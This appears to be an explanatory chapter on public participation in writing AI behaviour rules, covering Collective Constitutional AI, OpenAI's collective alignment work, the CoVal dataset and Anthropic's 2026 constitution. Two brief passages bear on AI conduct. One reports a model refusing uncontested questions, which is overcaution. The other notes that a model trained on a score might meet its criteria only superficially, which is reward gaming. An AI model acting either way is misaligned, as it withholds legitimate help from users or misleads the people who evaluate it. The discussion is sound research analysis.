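Individual ratings show that someone objected to an answer, but not what that person would want from the model on a different question. To find out, developers can ask people to vote on general principles or list what a good answer should contain, then use the results to train or grade the model. The developer still has to combine conflicting views, and someone has to decide what a principle requires in each case.

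AI companies already write such rules themselves. Anthropic calls its document for Claude a constitution, and OpenAI calls its rulebook the Model Spec. In Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic introduced in 2022, a language model uses a written principle to choose between two answers, and its choices replace some of the raters' choices in training.

### A constitution from public votes

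In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) asked members of the public to supply the principles. The researchers, from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, recruited 1,002 US adults, matched to the population by age, gender, income and geography. They could not match by race because their survey company's tools did not cover it. They screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because pilot runs without this filter had produced poor data.

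Participants used a version of Pol.is to vote "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on statements about how a chatbot should behave. The researchers supplied 21 initial statements, seven of them inspired by Anthropic's existing constitution. After 30 votes, participants could add statements of their own, whereas in generative social choice a language model writes the statements. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

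Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense, hateful statements and anything they considered out of scope, which left 275 statements. For example, they rejected a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, because the model had no way to report anything. Many of today's AI agents can send messages, so moderators would now have to consider that statement.

The researchers then ranked the statements by group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants into two opinion groups by how they had voted, and each statement s received the score

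consensus(s) = product over groups g of { share of g that agrees with s }

Because the formula multiplies the shares, a large group cannot make up for a small group's rejection. Of the three versions of S that supporters and opponents of the policy judged for fairness, Version 1, with 90% and 50% approval, scores 0.45. Version 2, with 70% on each side, scores 0.49, although fewer people approve of it overall. Version 3, with 90% and 72%, scores 0.65.

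Huang and colleagues took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 distinct ideas, the number in Anthropic's existing constitution. The effective cut-off was 0.723. A statement could reach it with 85% agreement in both groups, or with 100% in one and 72% in the other. A statement's score also depends on how many groups the algorithm finds. If 90% of every group supports a statement, it scores 0.81 with two groups but 0.59 with five, which is below the cut-off.

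This rule leaves out the most divisive statements, so the constitution gives little guidance on the matters that divided participants most. Few statements were that divisive. On half of all the statements, the shares who agreed and disagreed were at least 75 percentage points apart, and Huang and colleagues conclude that participants mostly agreed about how chatbots should behave. But broad statements are easy to agree with. Hardly anyone opposes a rule that the AI should be respectful, though people may disagree sharply about whether a particular answer about a religion is respectful.

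The researchers decided the final text. They merged similar statements and turned each into an instruction for the AI judge, so "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful". They worked independently at first, then settled differences by consensus, and tried to change the public's wording as little as possible.

### How the public's model behaved

Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public one put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility for people with disabilities, and more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid.

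| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (% correct) | 72.3 | 72.4 |
| School mathematics (% correct) | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| Helpfulness (Elo) | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness (Elo) | 0 | 22 |

Elo scores here summarise 500 head-to-head comparisons for each pair of models. A gap of 22 points means raters would prefer the model with Anthropic's constitution about 53% of the time. The difference in harmlessness was only just statistically significant, and the difference in helpfulness was not significant. The public's model showed less bias on all nine social characteristics in a test of stereotypes.

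The researchers also compared the models' answers to opinion poll questions with those of Americans across the political spectrum. Both models answered most like liberals, but the public's model was two to three percentage points less similar to each political group than the other model was. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined to give an opinion more often.

A constitution written by a representative sample therefore produced a model whose stated opinions were less representative. This is not necessarily a failure, because people can hold strong opinions and still want a chatbot to keep out of politics, just as a supporter of P could vote for a rule that leads to S. A vote on principles is a more direct measure of how people want the model to behave than rankings of answers are.

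The models also responded differently to provocative prompts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public's model explained why scientists accept it happened, while the other model refused to answer. When asked whether to legalise murder, the public's model argued against it, while the other declined to engage. Two of the researchers wrote these prompts to bring out differences, so the responses don't indicate how often the models diverged. Neither question is contested among informed people. Huang and colleagues had no direct measure of how well a model followed its constitution.

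### From rankings to changes in OpenAI's rulebook

OpenAI did the opposite, asking people to judge particular answers and inferring rules from their choices. For *Collective alignment* (2025), about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed 5 to 20 prompts, ranking four answers to each and explaining their choices. About a third lived in the United States, and everyone had to be able to read English. OpenAI selected the prompts, concentrating on cases where the right behaviour was a matter of opinion, and had a model write answers that reflected different views.

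The researchers had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same answers according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, humility, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the rules. OpenAI acknowledges that GPT-5 had already learned from data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules, so some of the agreement may come from that earlier training rather than the text. OpenAI also points out that a rule such as fulfilling requests "from any point on the opinion spectrum" has several plausible readings, which can lead to different rankings.

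Two procedures, neither of them a formal vote, produced the proposed changes to the Spec. In one, an AI model looked for patterns of disagreement, drafted changes, and kept those that brought GPT-5's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and an AI model checked whether participants' written reasons supported them. The researcher noticed things the automated method missed, such as participants' wish for the model to recognise indirect signs of suicidal intent, but would not be able to read every response from a much larger group. OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally and made the final decision.

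The best-documented change concerns political persuasion. According to OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a commercial summary of the project, the rules had allowed "general persuasive political content". The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) instead allows political content for "an unspecified or broad audience", whatever the topic, candidate or party, as long as it does not exploit the characteristics of a particular person or group. This mostly clarified what the model was already allowed to write, since the April edition (OpenAI, 2025) had given a persuasive speech for a candidate as an example of acceptable output.

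The October edition also has a new example, in which the model should agree to write a paragraph arguing that conversion therapy is outdated and harmful. The example may have come from the survey, since criticism of pseudoscience was one of the areas of disagreement. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit the process with several other improvements to the Spec in September 2025 but do not list them. The notes on updates in October 2025, December 2025 and August 2026 do not mention the process.

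OwnYourAI also reports two popular proposals that OpenAI did not adopt. Many participants wanted the model to write more tailored political content, which OpenAI refused because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting. A large share wanted erotica for consenting adults. OpenAI said this fitted its plans but it first needed more research and product work on safeguards.

By mid-October, OpenAI had announced that it would allow erotica for adults, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, defended the decision against public criticism (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025, *Sam Altman says OpenAI isn’t the ‘moral police of the world’*). The Spec published later that month still ruled out explicit stories. OpenAI has also kept its limits on targeted persuasion. Its *Political campaigning restrictions* prohibit campaign messages tailored to individuals or segments of the population, even if a person reviews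 them before they go out.

### Scoring answers by the public's criteria

The participants also rated criteria for a good answer, and OpenAI researchers published these criteria as a dataset in January 2026. For each prompt, participants in *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) rated six criteria from −10 (avoid this) to 10 (do this). They could also write and rate their own criteria, which nobody else rated. After the researchers used language models to remove unusable entries, 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria remained.

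A criterion shows the developer what someone wanted from an answer, which a ranking does not. On the question of whether a universal basic income would help the US economy, a criterion that the answer should give arguments on both sides had a positive average rating, and a criterion that it should take a clear, one-sided stance had a negative one.

The full version of CoVal keeps all the criteria. An answer's score on a prompt is

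score = sum over criteria c that the answer meets of { m(c) · n(c)^(1/4) } ÷ highest achievable total

Here m(c) is the average rating of criterion c, and n(c) is the number of people who rated it. The fourth root gives only slightly more weight to widely rated criteria. A criterion that 16 people rate 5 on average contributes 5 × 2 = 10 to the sum, the same as a criterion that one person writes and rates 10.

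Unlike rankings, the ratings record how much people care, but averaging them can hide disagreement. If eight people rate a one-sided stance at 10 and eight rate it at −10, the average is zero, the same as if all sixteen were indifferent.

The short version, CoVal-core, keeps up to four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, and an answer's score is the share of these it meets. A language model helped choose and rewrite the criteria, and people reviewed the results. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version "often reflects the biases of dominant perspectives in our participant pool".

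In one prompt, for example, a parent asks for help talking to their child about the family's beliefs on being gay. Under one core criterion, the answer should keep a neutral tone without personal opinions. Under another, it should affirm that same-sex relationships are as morally legitimate as heterosexual ones. A devout parent could reasonably feel that meeting the second criterion violates the first. Applying the criteria also takes judgment. In the published scores, two GPT-5 models are marked as meeting both, although one included a sample script for families whose faith reserves sex for marriage between a man and a woman.

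### What the CoVal validation measures

Hitzig and colleagues tested the scores on 140 of the prompts with 982 people, 685 returning and 297 new. Each prompt had three answers: the crowd's favourite from the first study, a rewrite of it that followed some of the criteria, and a rewrite for general quality. When two answers had different CoVal scores, participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

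The researchers also combined everyone's rankings into one crowd ranking for each prompt by averaging each answer's position across participants, which is the Borda rule in another form. The full version matched the crowd's order on 75% of pairs, and the short version on 76%. In the main example, S comes first again under this rule, with an average position of 1.7, compared with 1.8 for P and 2.5 for Q. CoVal therefore measures agreement with the crowd by the same rule that standard reward training tends to follow.

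The choice of rule affects what the two figures mean. In the main example, a score that matched the Borda order perfectly would agree with only 63% of individual comparisons, because the raters disagree. A score that followed the majorities and put P first would agree with 70% of individual comparisons but match the Borda order on only two pairs out of three. Low agreement with individuals can therefore reflect real disagreement among them, and high agreement with the crowd does not show that most people would prefer the winning answer.

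The results were weaker on the four original answers, where the full version matched the crowd on 61% of pairs and the short version on 58%. Hitzig and colleagues caution that the two sets of answers are hard to compare. But the original answers covered a wider range of scores, which should have made them easier to rank. In the second test, a language model had rewritten one of the three answers to follow the criteria, which may have raised agreement.

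Hitzig and colleagues present CoVal as a tool for research and diagnosis, and say that no single way of combining the criteria is correct. They warn that a model trained to maximise the score might learn to satisfy the criteria only superficially. The criteria do not bind OpenAI, but the company has released the full ratings, so outsiders can try a different formula or calculate scores for one group of participants.

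### Anthropic's constitution of 2026

Anthropic presents its current rules as its own, and says in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that they describe its vision for Claude's values and behaviour. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026), in *Claude's Constitution*, list five people and several Claude models among the authors and thank Anthropic colleagues and external reviewers. Willison (2026) counted fifteen external reviewers by name, including a Catholic priest and a Catholic bishop. Reviewers can point out mistakes and omissions, but fifteen people are not a representative sample of the public, and reviewing the rules is different from voting on them.

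Anthropic says in the web edition of *Claude's Constitution* that it wrote the document mainly for Claude and put precision ahead of accessibility, while OpenAI says in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) that it writes the Model Spec mainly for people. Writing for people makes it easier for outsiders to object to a particular rule, but OpenAI still decides whether to change it.

In March 2026, Anthropic published a study of nearly 81,000 Claude users' hopes and fears about AI, described in its *Societal Impacts*. The users lived in 159 countries, according to Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026). The team behind the study says it uses its findings to improve Claude. But the participants were users who accepted an invitation, and they described what they wanted from AI instead of choosing between principles. Although the study included about 80 times as many people as the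 earlier constitution experiment, it did not give them a comparable role in writing the rules.

### Company vetoes and legitimacy

OpenAI introduces its project with the principle that "no single person or institution should define" ideal AI behaviour for everyone. Huang and colleagues, drawing on the philosopher Iason Gabriel, argue that people who disagree about principles may still accept the outcome of a fair process. Whether these projects used a fair process depends partly on who set the agenda and who made the final decision.

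OpenAI can refuse any change to the Model Spec. According to OpenAI, any employee can propose changes, and a broad group from different parts of the company approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several considerations. The company is less willing to accept public proposals for rules with higher authority, which developers and users cannot override.

There are good reasons for a veto in some cases. OpenAI points out that participants judged single prompts and did not have to weigh the effects on society. Someone may want a persuasive message written just for them without considering the effects of campaigns producing millions of them. In the October Spec, OpenAI adds that if the model tailored its arguments to anyone who asked, people could pretend to be the person they wanted to manipulate. A survey of individual preferences does not measure these harms, so a majority in favour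 of tailored persuasion does not settle whether to allow it.

But OpenAI's veto has the most effect on disputed rules, where public input is supposed to matter most. An average agreement of 80% is weak evidence of legitimacy if most of it comes from rules that hardly anyone disputes. On political persuasion, OpenAI adopted a clarification but refused the larger change. On erotica, it shared the participants' goal but decided the timing itself. OpenAI's reasons may be sound in both cases, but participants who disagreed could not overrule it.

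The choice of prompts limited participants' influence even before the review. Hitzig and colleagues report that the prompts started from realistic scenarios based on sections of the existing Model Spec. This makes it easier to compare people's choices with the rules, but it is a poor way to discover concerns the rules do not cover. Participants in the Pol.is experiment could raise new issues, although moderators decided which ones went to a vote.

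The two approaches also have different weaknesses. Voting on principles favours wording that everybody can accept, which may be too vague to settle a dispute. OpenAI wants the Spec to "sharpen disagreements, not hide them behind agreeable language", but a rule that does this will probably receive less support from opposing groups. Judging specific answers reveals disagreement sooner, but the developer then has to infer a general rule, which participants may not recognise as what they meant.

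OpenAI acknowledges that it did not ask participants to approve the final wording, and that people may find a process with many automated steps hard to interpret. Automation is useful because reading every explanation becomes impossible as the number of participants grows. The final check does not need it, since a thousand people could each read a handful of proposed rules. OpenAI could show participants each rule with a few answers the rule would permit or forbid, ask whether they still support it, and publish the result alongside its decision.

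*Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* argues that it is too early for Anthropic to make its constitution difficult to amend, because circumstances will change and public debate has barely begun. But a company that can easily amend its rules can also easily remove a rule that came from the public. The company could keep the power to make urgent changes and still commit to asking the public again before reversing such a rule.
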